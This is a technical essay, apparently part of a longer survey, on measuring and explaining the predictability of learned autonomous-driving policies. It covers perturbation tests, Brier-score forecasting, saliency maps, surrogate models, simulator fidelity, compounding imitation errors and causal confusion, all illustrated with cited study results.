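Closed-loop runs vary more, because a tiny difference in one plan changes the situation in which the next plan starts. In *VLG-Drive* (2026), small variations in a graphics processor's arithmetic shifted the first plan by a few centimetres. The score of a single simulated drive then had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between runs on the same type of processor, although the average over all the repeated drives changed by only 0.4 points. Developers can rely on that average to compare two models, but it doesn't predict what will happen on a passenger's particular drive.

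Some of the spread may come from the simulator. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran one scene in the CARLA simulator five times with the same seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the simulated physics diverged. An engineer can look for the cause of a spread the same way, by finding the first moment when two recordings differ.

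### Changing one thing

A perturbation test needs one change that shouldn't affect the decision and one that should. At the crosswalk, an engineer could change the colour of the pedestrian's coat, then move her from the kerb into the road. If the colour change alters the vehicle's trajectory as much as the move does, people will find the vehicle hard to predict.

The test also needs a control for the size of the change to the input. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) describes a procedure that hides the moving road users in 15,364 recorded samples, then hides random patches of equal area instead. If both shifted the trajectory equally, the model would be reacting to missing pixels rather than missing road users. The random patches are a control, like the paraphrases in the tests of reasoning traces.

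Bulat and colleagues placed 14 different objects at the roadside, one at a time. Each stuck out half a metre into the lane and left about 8 metres free, so the type of object shouldn't have mattered. A learned policy called TFv6 passed 12 of them in all three runs. It did not pass the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, in two of three runs each. If the four runs where it did not pass had fallen at random among the 42, they would have been confined to two objects only about 1 per cent of the time. That suggests TFv6 reacts to the type of object, though Bulat and colleagues want more runs before concluding that.

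They also varied something that should matter, the width of the gap between two parked cars. It ranged from 3.64 metres to nothing, in 12 steps with three runs each. The vehicle was 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers counted any gap under 2.30 metres as blocked. For most policies they could estimate a boundary $x^*$, the width at which the policy attempts the gap half the time, by fitting a curve to the results:

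$$P(\text{attempt}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x-x^*)}}$$

Here $x$ is the width and $\beta$ sets how abruptly the behaviour changes.

| Policy | Boundary | Stops at blocked gaps, of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 3.14 m | 12 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 12 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 12 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 11 |
| SimLingo | None: always attempts | 0 |
| BridgeDrive | None: always attempts | 0 |

An engineer can use this curve to forecast whether the policy will attempt a gap. If $\beta$ were 10 per metre for TFv6, she could give an 86 per cent chance that it will attempt a 3-metre gap and a 14 per cent chance that it will attempt a 2.64-metre gap. She would be nearly certain about much wider or narrower gaps.

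But the forecast doesn't hold for other obstacles. When a vending machine and two street barriers formed the gap, TFv6 attempted every width from 3.06 metres down to 2.32. An engineer using the boundary from the parked cars would have expected it to stop at the narrower gaps.

### Searching for the smallest change

Engineers can also search for the smallest change $\delta$ to a scene $s$ that makes the policy $\pi$ choose a different manoeuvre:

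$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad\text{such that}\quad \pi(s+\delta)\neq\pi(s)$$

Suppose the vehicle yields to a pedestrian half a metre from the kerb but drives past one 2.5 metres from the kerb. The engineer tests 1.5 metres, keeps the half of the range in which the decision changes, and repeats. After eight steps she knows where the decision changes to within a centimetre. If outcomes vary between runs, she also has to repeat each step, and 20 runs per step would take 160 drives.

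Halving the range works only if the decision changes just once across it. TFv6 didn't behave that way in front of a vending machine and two waste bins. It didn't drive past them in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into the lane, but it did in all three runs in which they stuck out furthest.

When many things can change at once, researchers use programs that adjust the paths of other road users until the policy fails. The engineer has to decide what counts as a small change. Moving a cyclist 10 centimetres sideways and making her 0.1 metres per second faster are measured in different units, so the result depends on how the program weighs them against each other.

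Any policy that yields in some scenes and not in others has to switch somewhere, and close to that point a difference of a centimetre will flip the decision. This sensitivity becomes a fault when the switch lies where people don't expect it, or when something irrelevant causes it, such as the colour of a coat. Unlike the formal proofs described earlier, a search that finds no flip doesn't prove that there isn't one.

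### Scoring a forecast

In a forecasting test, a person or a program gives the probability of a manoeuvre before seeing it. The Brier score is the mean squared error of these probabilities:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

For each encounter $i$, $f_i$ is the forecast probability that the vehicle will yield, and $o_i$ is 1 if it yields and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores zero. If the vehicle yields in 90 per cent of encounters, someone who always forecasts 90 per cent scores $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$. She knows how often the vehicle yields but nothing about when, so her score is a sensible reference. The skill of any other forecaster is

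$$1-\frac{B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

A Brier score of 0.045 gives a skill of 0.5. A skill of zero means the forecasts were no better than the reference, and a negative skill means they were worse.

Raw accuracy can hide most of this difference. Suppose the vehicle yields in 99 of 110 encounters. A forecaster puts the chance of yielding at 100 per cent in 90 of them, and the vehicle yields every time. In the other 20 she puts it at 45 per cent, and the vehicle yields in nine. Her Brier score is 0.045. If she has to answer yes or no, she gets 101 of 110 right, or 92 per cent, while someone who always answers "yes" gets 90 per cent. Their accuracy is almost equal, but her forecasts are much more useful to a pedestrian because only she identified the 20 encounters that included all 11 failures to yield.

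The reference forecast should also use conditions that any observer can see, such as a red light. Suppose half the encounters are at red lights, where the vehicle always stops, and it yields in 80 per cent of the rest. A forecaster who knows only these two rates gets a Brier score of 0.08. If the reference uses only the overall rate of 90 per cent, this forecaster has a skill of 0.11 just from noticing the light. Average surprisal, introduced earlier, could replace the Brier score, but one wrong forecast of 100 per cent would make it infinite.

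### Explanations and people's forecasts

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested how well people could predict a simulated car's actions on a three-lane highway. The 231 online participants watched a one-minute video of the car and then four eight-second clips. After each clip, they predicted the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. They then repeated the tasks with an explanation of how the car makes decisions. Depending on the participant, this was a decision tree, a program made of if-else rules, a text generated from the tree, or a simplified version of that text.

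Participants given the tree did best, correctly answering an estimated 1.1 more of the four questions than those given the basic text and 1.3 more than those given the simplified text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. Ratings and accuracy also diverged when a language model graded the explanations from AXIS.

The experiment shows that some explanation formats helped more than others. It is weaker evidence that having an explanation is better than having none, because no group answered the questions a second time without one, and people might improve just by seeing the clips again. Tambwekar and Gombolay also found that people with little computer science experience improved more with the simplified text than with the tree. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, since only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computer science experience.

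One of their scores adds a participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong, which rewards overconfidence. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.12 points per question if she reports a confidence of 0.6, but 0.20 if she reports 1. With the Brier score, she does best by reporting the probability she actually believes.

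Other studies did compare giving people explanations with giving them none. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two groups of 25 people tried to predict how a car would behave in a simple racing simulation. The group that saw typical examples of the car's decisions predicted its failures better but was no more confident overall. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) asked people to predict an AI agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. Its generated explanations raised the odds of a correct answer at least fourfold over each alternative, including no explanation. People did not do significantly better with explanations written by experts.

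Explanations don't always help. Gyevnár and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write explanations using the AXIS simulator, then gave them to a language model to read. The reader identified a vehicle's goal 73 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent without an explanation, but its accuracy on the next action fell from 53 to 45 per cent. Both changes could be due to chance, but a reader could plausibly learn where a car is going and still misjudge what it will do next.

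People can also predict a system's behaviour well while having the wrong explanation for it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms That Are Available, Compact, and Aligned* (2026), which isn't about driving, compared people's ideas of an algorithm's objective with the true one. Participants who had the objective exactly right predicted the algorithm's behaviour with 97.5 per cent accuracy. But 8 per cent of participants reached at least 80 per cent accuracy with an idea that had little or nothing to do with the real objective. Their predictions would probably fail in situations where the imagined and real objectives called for different actions.

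Researchers can score the reason along with the action. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a joint F1 score for a network that predicts both from a dashboard camera. A prediction counts as a hit only if it pairs a correct action with a correct reason, and the dataset has 33 possible pairs. Suppose the correct pairs are "stop, pedestrian" and "stop, traffic light", and the network predicts "stop, pedestrian" and "stop, traffic sign". It has one hit, one false alarm and one miss, so its joint F1 is $2/(2+1+1) = 0.5$, although the action is right. The correct reasons come from the dataset's labels, so a high score shows that the network's reasons match the labels, but they may not be the reasons that determined its action.

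### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of a camera image that seem to have mattered most to a decision. One common method calculates how much the braking $b$ would change if each pixel $x_i$ became slightly brighter:

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial b}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

If a saliency map highlighted the crosswalk stripes but not the pedestrian, an engineer might predict that the vehicle would keep driving if the stripes were removed. That warning would be very useful if the map were accurate.

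Saliency maps often don't show what a driving network has learned. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) summarises a sanity check that Adebayo and others published in 2018. The check replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, or randomises the labels it learns from, and many saliency maps stay the same. A network with random weights has learned nothing about pedestrians, so a map that looks the same for both networks can't show what the trained one learned, and may only trace the outlines in the image. Patapati and colleagues also cite research in which the popular method Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving policy never used.

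Some researchers conclude that a model should produce its action and its reason together, which they expect to eliminate mismatches between the two. The experiments on Alpamayo make that hard to believe, since it produces both in one run and they still disagree. A perturbation test is a better check on a saliency map. An engineer can hide the highlighted pixels, then hide an equal area elsewhere, and compare how much each change affects the braking.

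### Surrogates

Engineers can study a surrogate instead of the policy itself. A surrogate is a simpler model, fitted to the policy, that people can read or run in advance. *AutoPreview* (2021) describes a tool that turns an autopilot's policy into an explainable one that people can explore online. Its preliminary results suggest that exploring the explainable policy helps people predict exactly when the autopilot will act.

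A surrogate's fidelity is the share of scenes in which it chooses the same manoeuvre as the policy. Like raw accuracy, raw fidelity is misleading when the policy usually makes the same choice. If the vehicle yields in 90 per cent of encounters, a surrogate that always yields has a fidelity of 90 per cent but no skill. The engineer should measure fidelity on scenes not used to fit the surrogate, and separately on scenes where a small change would flip the policy's choice.

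Bulat and colleagues' results show how much fidelity can vary between types of scene. TFv6 and BridgeDrive both learned from the driving of the rule-based expert, so an engineer might hope to predict their driving by using the expert, whose rules she can read, as a surrogate. This would have worked when a vending machine blocked part of the lane, because all three hit the machine in all 36 of their runs. At the blocked gaps between parked cars, the expert and TFv6 stopped every time but BridgeDrive never did, so the expert would have been wrong about BridgeDrive in every case.

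### Tracing decisions to training experiences

A policy that learned by trial and error may avoid an action because it once went badly. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trace a simulated car's decisions to such events. Their agent has no neural network. It keeps a table with a value for every action in every situation, and takes the action with the highest value. After each step of training, it adjusts one entry:

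$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment, and $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. If the drive ends at $s'$, the term for later rewards is left out. The car loses 100 points for leaving the road, which also ends the drive, so the value of the action that caused it falls sharply.

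The training software logged every adjustment, so the researchers could replay the log without certain events and calculate exactly what the table would have contained. They made two variants of the agent. One left out all the bad experiences, such as collisions, road departures and touching the lane edge, and the other kept them but removed their penalties. On the complete route, the original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions, and neither variant reached it from any.

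Irfan and colleagues then found 47 decisions, made shortly before a variant failed, where the original agent would have acted differently. For each one, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the original agent's choice if they were removed or lost their penalties. In 46 cases, changing the experiences in this way made the original agent choose the same action as the failing variant, and in 25 a single experience was enough.

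In one of these cases, the original agent would steer left and brake instead of going straight and accelerating, because it assigned steering left and braking a value 6.14 higher. The researchers traced this to training episode 435, in which going straight and accelerating had taken the car off the road. Without that experience, the agent valued going straight 1.49 higher. With the experience but without its penalty, it still valued turning left higher, but by only 0.48.

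This explanation is very precise, but it mostly covers decisions that the trained agent didn't have to make. The failures came from the variants, and the original agent passed through the situation in question in only 38 of the 140 drives from which the 47 decisions came. Many of its choices on the complete route were also nearly ties, so removing one experience could easily change them. When the researchers gave the original agent control at nine of these moments, it recovered and reached the goal three times. Without the relevant experiences, it failed all nine times.

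The test environment was only a 232-metre loop with four right turns, one parked vehicle and one pedestrian, which the agent perceived through seven simple measurements. The exact replay also depends on the agent's use of a table. In a neural network, one experience adjusts weights that affect many situations, so Irfan and colleagues expect that researchers would have to estimate its influence instead. For a small agent, though, the method could show engineers which decisions depend on one or two events, and it would be sensible to test those again after any further training.

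### What a clean record proves

Suppose an engineer forecasts the manoeuvre in 3,000 independent scenarios and is right every time. If her true error rate were $p$, the probability of getting them all right would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. This equals 5 per cent when $p$ is about 0.001, so she can say with 95 per cent confidence that her error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. When all $n$ forecasts are correct, the upper limit at the same confidence level is roughly $3/n$.

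That may not be low enough. A vehicle that meets 100 such scenarios a day could still surprise someone every ten days, and a fleet of 1,000 could do so 100 times a day. To show a rate below one in a million, the engineer would need about three million scenarios without a surprise.

A clean record over a few runs is weak evidence of a low failure rate. TFv6 passed a traffic cone in all three runs, but a policy that failed 60 per cent of the time would do the same in about one of every 16 sets of three runs. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after three clean runs is 63 per cent. For all 36 runs with the 12 objects that TFv6 always passed, the limit is 8 per cent, but it applies only to the average failure rate across those objects.

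The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. *MOVER* (2026) warns about this assumption when it counts collisions in 15,357 checks of planned paths. One observation can produce a collision at several points in time, and consecutive observations come from the same scene, so the checks provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks would. If the engineer's 3,000 scenarios were ten moments from each of 300 drives, and all ten moments from a drive always had the same result, they would count as only 300 independent scenarios, and the limit would be 1 per cent.

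The limit also applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way as those tested. If 30 of the 3,000 took place at night, the limit for night driving alone is 9.5 per cent, so a company that moved the vehicle to a night service could no longer rely on the 0.1 per cent limit. An adversarial search selects scenes for their difficulty, so a policy's record on them is not an estimate of its record in traffic.

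### How far to trust the simulator

Few developers can stage thousands of encounters with pedestrians on a real street, so most of these tests take place in simulation. Errors in the simulator can look like faults in the policy. Of the 23 objects Bulat and colleagues considered for their roadside test, seven passed every check of the scene's design but tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road when the simulation started. In another scene, the oncoming cars crashed into each other before the test vehicle arrived. The researchers removed these cases, which might otherwise have been counted as faults in the policy.

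A simulator can also hide the effects of slow planning. In the *VLG-Drive* tests, the simulation paused while the model made each plan. A real vehicle at 30 km/h travels more than 4 metres during half a second of planning, so a slow model could look much safer in this simulator than it would be on the road.

Even the timing of the simulator's software can affect the result. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs with identical settings gave different results, partly because the programs weren't synchronized. The paper then simulates a lap using several models of the vehicle's physics and compares each simulation with a recording of the real lap to see how good it was.

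Developers could make a similar comparison for decisions by finding the gap width at which a policy stops the vehicle in simulation, then using the simulated results to forecast what the real vehicle will do at the same gaps on a test track. The Brier score of those forecasts would indicate how far to trust the simulator for that type of scene. Bulat and colleagues report no such comparison, and they acknowledge that their boundaries may not hold for real vehicles.

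### Testing each new release

A forecast based on tests of one software version may fail for the next. Bulat and colleagues show this with a warehouse robot that must drive through gaps between stacks of cartons. They compared its released software with a version trained further on other obstacles.

| | Released version | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed through a wide enough gap without contact | 11 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
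| Stopped at a blocked gap | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The new version hit the cartons at every blocked gap, but its average score for correct decisions across the study's three types of obstacle rose from 0.34 to 0.50. A developer who looked only at that average would have released it as an improvement, and workers who had learned that the robot stops at blocked gaps would have been wrong every time.

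Driving policies can change in the same way. The study includes three saved versions of a policy called PlanT 2.0, all with average driving scores between 70 and 73. At the blocked gaps between parked cars, one version stopped in three of 12 runs, and the other two never stopped.

Repeating the same training with a different random seed can also produce a different policy. In *CLOVER* (2026), three training runs with different seeds ended with average scores within 0.02 points of each other. But in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the rate of catastrophic failures ranged from 8 to 50 per cent between seeds on the easiest setting of a driving simulator. Policies with similar averages can still make different decisions. For example, if two policies each yield in 90 per cent of encounters but fail to yield in different ones, they disagree in 20 per cent of encounters.

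Developers should therefore run the old and new versions on the same scenes and list every decision that changed. This takes a lot of computing. Bulat and colleagues needed about 220 hours on one graphics processor to test seven policies, with only three runs per scene. Developers can reuse the scenes for each release. But if they also train the policy on the scenes it failed, they can no longer use a clean record on those scenes to put an upper limit on the rate of surprises elsewhere. They need to keep some scenes out of training and replace them once the results have influenced the design.

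## Why complex learned policies are hard to predict

Tests can measure how often forecasts of a learned policy fail, but engineers also need to know why they fail and what could be done about it. Some causes are limits of principle, which would remain no matter how much information and computing power a forecaster had. Others are limits of knowledge about the policy, the road or the people on it. The rest are limits of current engineering, which developers already know how to reduce, though doing so involves trade-offs.

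### Random sampling

Some planners choose partly at random, for a good reason. Suppose that half the human drivers in the training data pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, with steering values of −1 and +1. If a network can output only one value $a$, its mean squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2=a^2+1$$

This is smallest at $a=0$, so the network learns to steer straight at the island.

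Diffusion planners avoid this. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, describe the training of one for a simulated car. The software mixes a recorded action $a_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero and the mixture becomes almost pure noise. The network learns to estimate the noise from the mixture and the image of the scene. To drive, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an action is left. Different starting noise can lead to different valid actions for the same image, such as passing left or right. When the car had no route to follow, it took different turns on some drives, but the researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

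Models that pick tokens at random can also reach different decisions about the same scene. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) had small models watch videos, many showing accidents, and choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. In videos where stopping was right, one version of the model Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right answer 21.7 per cent of the time. When it answered 16 times per video, at least one answer was right in 76.7 per cent of the videos, so its decision must have varied between answers in many of them. Sixteen random guesses among three options would almost always include the right one, so the higher figure isn't a sign of skill.

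Developers can reduce this variation by combining several samples. The planner in *DRIFT* (2026) uses a learned component to combine its candidate trajectories into one. Across ten random seeds, its average score on a standard benchmark stayed between 89.48 and 89.64. But random changes in individual scenes mostly cancel out in an average over the benchmark's 12,146 scenes (*SUV*). The average would vary about this much if one scene in 75 scored either 0 or 100 at random with each seed and the rest never changed.

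A planner that samples a new plan at every step can also keep switching between different plans. *SanD-Planner* (2026) reports that a robot facing a pillar sometimes switched between passing left and right until it hit something. Giving the planner information about its previous plan made it more consistent. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in a planner for cars.

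Sampling is a practical limit on prediction, because an engineer who knows the random seed can reproduce every draw, and a developer can fix the seed. Neither helps a pedestrian who doesn't know the seed. With a fixed seed, the car would pass the island on the same side whenever the input was identical, but the choice of side could still be arbitrary.

### Rounding and timing

Identical inputs can produce different outputs even without sampling, because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In double-precision arithmetic, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on its design and on how many requests it handles together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a calculation can be repeatable for a fixed group of requests and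 still change when other requests share the processor. A car's computer can avoid this by handling only its own requests, but an engineer who reruns the model on different hardware may get a different decision.

Such differences matter when two options are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that language models' outputs varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, even though the models always picked the most probable token. The two most probable tokens often had nearly the same probability. Once a model picks a different token, all the later text can change. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), reasoning models diverged on essentially every maths problem within about the first 100 tokens. Driving models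 that write a single sentence have fewer chances to diverge.

Developers can largely prevent this. In the 2025 tests, more precise arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation. The 2026 paper presents software that gives identical results on different processor designs. It also mentions an earlier method that made outputs independent of group size but slowed a central calculation by about 20 per cent.

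A car's programs also run in parallel and exchange messages whose arrival times vary. Suppose the planner starts just before the perception software reports that a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The planner then uses her old position and reacts a tenth of a second later than it otherwise would, after a vehicle at 30 km/h has moved another 0.8 metres. *Xronos* (2022) found that messages in Autoware.Auto, an open-source driving system, arrived in different orders, so the planner and the program connected to the vehicle's controls could have conflicting information about the vehicle's state.

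*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) attributes a similar problem in ROS 2, a software framework for robots, to scheduling that depends on physical time. *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR* (2019) found that a software platform for cars also leaves the processing order of messages undefined. Both papers propose ways to make programs run in a repeatable order, so this problem is also a limit of engineering.

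### Small changes near a decision boundary

Any policy that yields in some situations but not others has a boundary where its decision flips, and how often this causes wrong forecasts depends on the observer's information. Suppose the vehicle yields to anyone within 1.5 metres of the kerb, and pedestrians are equally likely to stand anywhere from 0 to 4 metres from it. An observer who can judge the distance to within 20 centimetres can't be sure of the decision when the pedestrian is between 1.3 and 1.7 metres away, which is 10 per cent of encounters. Halving the measurement error would halve that share.

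A learned policy's boundary depends on far more than one distance, so nobody can map all of it. The large number of inputs also allows many tiny changes to add up. Imagine a network whose braking is a weighted sum of a million pixel brightnesses, each between 0 and 1. Each pixel has a weight of 0.0005 metres per second squared, positive or negative. If someone changes every pixel by 0.004 in whichever direction increases braking, the vehicle brakes harder by

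$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 \times 0.004 = 2 \text{ m/s}^2$$

That is as much braking as in a gentle stop, and it is caused by a change in brightness that most people would not notice. If each pixel went up or down by 0.004 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and braking would typically change by only 0.002 metres per second squared. Real networks are not simple sums, but the example shows why a policy can be stable under ordinary camera noise and still be vulnerable to a deliberately altered image.

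Better measurements and more tests can reduce wrong forecasts near a boundary, so the limit is mostly one of knowledge.

### Errors that accumulate

Even a small error rate at each step makes a whole drive hard to forecast. Suppose a surrogate model chooses the same action as the driving policy in 99 per cent of steps, and the policy plans ten times a second. If errors at different steps are independent, the probability that the two agree on every step for ten seconds is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

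Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If the surrogate were wrong at every step of one drive in a hundred and right everywhere else, it would still agree in 99 per cent of steps and would forecast 99 per cent of drives perfectly. If it made exactly one error in every drive, it would forecast none perfectly. Engineers therefore need to measure agreement over whole drives as well as single steps.

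When forecasting a drive, errors also affect later forecasts. If the surrogate wrongly forecasts that the vehicle will change lanes, it has to make its next forecast from the wrong lane. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for policies that imitate an expert. Their mathematics also applies to a surrogate, which imitates the driving policy.

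Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the argument. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitator makes a mistake at a step where it has made none before, and let $H$ be the number of steps. In the worst case, the imitator never recovers from its first mistake. The probability of making that mistake at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it spoils the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, including step $t$ itself. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore

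$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\;\le\;\varepsilon H^2$$

It also can't exceed $H$, so the bound is $\min\{H,\varepsilon H^2\}$. In $\varepsilon H^2$, one factor of $H$ comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that the mistake spoils.

With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, an imitator that never recovers loses an average of 4.9 steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200, almost four times as many. One that always recovers at once would lose only 0.1 steps out of 100 and 0.2 out of 200.

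Rajaraman and colleagues also proved that no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth in every environment, even if it can query the expert while learning. For any method, there is an environment where the loss is at least of order $|\mathcal{S}|H^2/N$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible situations and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. If the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to each action, the growth can be slower, at most of order $H^{3/2}$. A good simulator could therefore help an engineer forecast further ahead.

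So in the worst case, the accumulation of errors is a fundamental limit. Errors are usually easier to correct on roads than in the environments in the proof. A car that drifts ten centimetres sideways can steer back, particularly if its training included recovering from such errors. Ross and Bagnell got better results in two video games by training over several rounds of play, which gave the learner practice in situations that its own actions had caused. Engineers can also limit accumulation by restarting each forecast from the vehicle's actual position, but each forecast then covers less time.

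### Causal confusion

A policy can imitate human drivers almost perfectly for the wrong reason. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds, and the training data records its speed ten times a second. The car is stationary in 300 records and moving in the next. A network that repeats the last recorded speed gets 300 of the 301 right, or 99.7 per cent, but on the road it would never leave the light.

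In causal confusion, a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right action in its training data but doesn't cause it. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine illustrated this in 2019 with a network that receives images of both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. It then predicts the recorded driver's actions well, but when it drives the car itself, the light doesn't come on until it has braked.

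Researchers had encountered the problem much earlier. In 2005, Muller and others trained a small off-road vehicle to avoid obstacles using camera images. According to *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025), the first researchers to report the effect proposed giving the network only one image at a time. With several images, a network can infer the vehicle's past motion from how irrelevant objects shift between them, even without being given the vehicle's speed.

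Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, tested how much a current end-to-end model, VAD-tiny, relies on the vehicle's speed. They altered only the speed reported to the model and left the recorded scenes unchanged. They did the same with CausalVAD, a version they had trained to depend less on misleading associations. The table shows the average error of the planned path over three seconds.

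| Speed reported to the model | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m | 2.84 m |
| One and a half times the true speed | 4.08 m | 3.26 m |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |

The models clearly rely on speed, but so should any planner, because a vehicle's position in one second depends on its current speed. If a planner wrongly registers the vehicle as stationary, its path will be too short even if it interprets the scene perfectly. The test doesn't separate this legitimate use of speed from mistaken use.

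About 75 per cent of the scenes in the dataset involve driving straight. VAD-tiny's average error was 0.75 metres in those scenes and 1.07 metres in turns, while CausalVAD's rose less, from 0.55 to 0.69 metres. CausalVAD's smaller increase suggests that VAD-tiny had partly learned to treat going straight as the default, although turns may also be harder to plan.

Changing the scene while keeping the speed correct is more informative. In accident videos, Oh and Lee covered either an object that contributed to the accident or one that didn't. People changed their decisions only when the contributing object was covered. The models changed theirs at similar rates in both cases, including models trained to reason about how the accident could have been avoided. That training mainly made them more cautious. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it raised accuracy from 21.7 to 45.7 per cent where stopping was right,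 but lowered it from 59.3 to 45.1 per cent where keeping speed was right.

Song and colleagues found that models without images could score as well as models with them. Together with the tests with covered objects, this finding is good evidence that causal confusion persists in recent models. Those tests used small models choosing between three actions, though, so their results may not hold for large commercial systems.

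Developers have several ways to reduce a driving network's reliance on the car's own motion. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes how ChauffeurNet, an earlier network, was trained with the car's past motion randomly hidden so that it couldn't always rely on that information. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) describes a network that keeps the vehicle's own motion separate from the scene for part of its calculation. The paper warns that a fast car "driving by inertia" could fail to avoid a sudden obstacle.

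If a misleading cue and the real cause always occur together in the recordings, more recordings of the same kind can't show which one the network uses. An engineer can find out by changing one without the other. Such experiments can reduce the uncertainty that causal confusion creates, but only if someone thinks of the right cue to test.

### People who react to the vehicle

Even with a complete understanding of the policy, an engineer would need a model of the pedestrian to forecast an encounter between her and the vehicle, because each reacts to the other. She may step out because the vehicle seems to be slowing, and the vehicle may slow because she seems about to step out. A brief delay by either can decide whether she crosses first or the vehicle drives on.

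Simulations give some idea of how much these reactions matter. In a non-reactive simulation, other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the test vehicle does. In a reactive one, they respond to it. These are scores that Pei and colleagues report for the nuPlan benchmark:

| Planner and set of scenes | Non-reactive traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner, standard scenes | 89.87 | 82.38 |
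| ExecDiffuser, standard scenes | 92.37 | 87.11 |
| PDM-Closed, standard scenes | 92.84 | 92.12 |
| PDM-Closed, hard scenes | 65.08 | 75.19 |

The two learned planners scored lower when the traffic reacted than when it was recorded. PDM-Closed, which relies on rules, scored almost the same with both kinds of traffic in standard scenes, and much higher with reactive traffic in hard ones. One possible reason is that reactive vehicles can brake to avoid the test vehicle, while recorded ones can't. These scores measure driving quality, not predictability, but they show that an engineer can't safely use results from one kind of traffic to forecast results in the other. The simulated drivers are also only models of real ones.

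A forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. For example, a vehicle might display whether it is about to brake, while a driver in the next lane will merge in front of it only if that won't make it brake. If the display shows no braking, she merges and the vehicle has to brake. If it shows braking, she stays in her lane and the vehicle doesn't need to brake. Either forecast turns out false, however well the engineers understand the vehicle and the driver.

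That limits prediction in principle, but only when people see the forecast and act against it. The limit disappears if the forecast is conditional, such as "will brake if you merge". Most interaction problems come instead from limited knowledge of other people.

### Unfamiliar situations

A neural network produces an output for any image, including one unlike anything in its training data. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, a learner has no information about what the expert would do in a situation missing from that data. The network may respond to such a situation the same way each time, but its response depends on what it happened to learn from other situations. Alpamayo-1.5, for example, responded poorly to artificially added fires and falling cyclists.

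Engineers can't list every such situation beforehand, so some systems are designed to detect unfamiliar input while the car is driving. One such detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because it is trained only on familiar scenes, it should reconstruct strange ones badly, and a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm.

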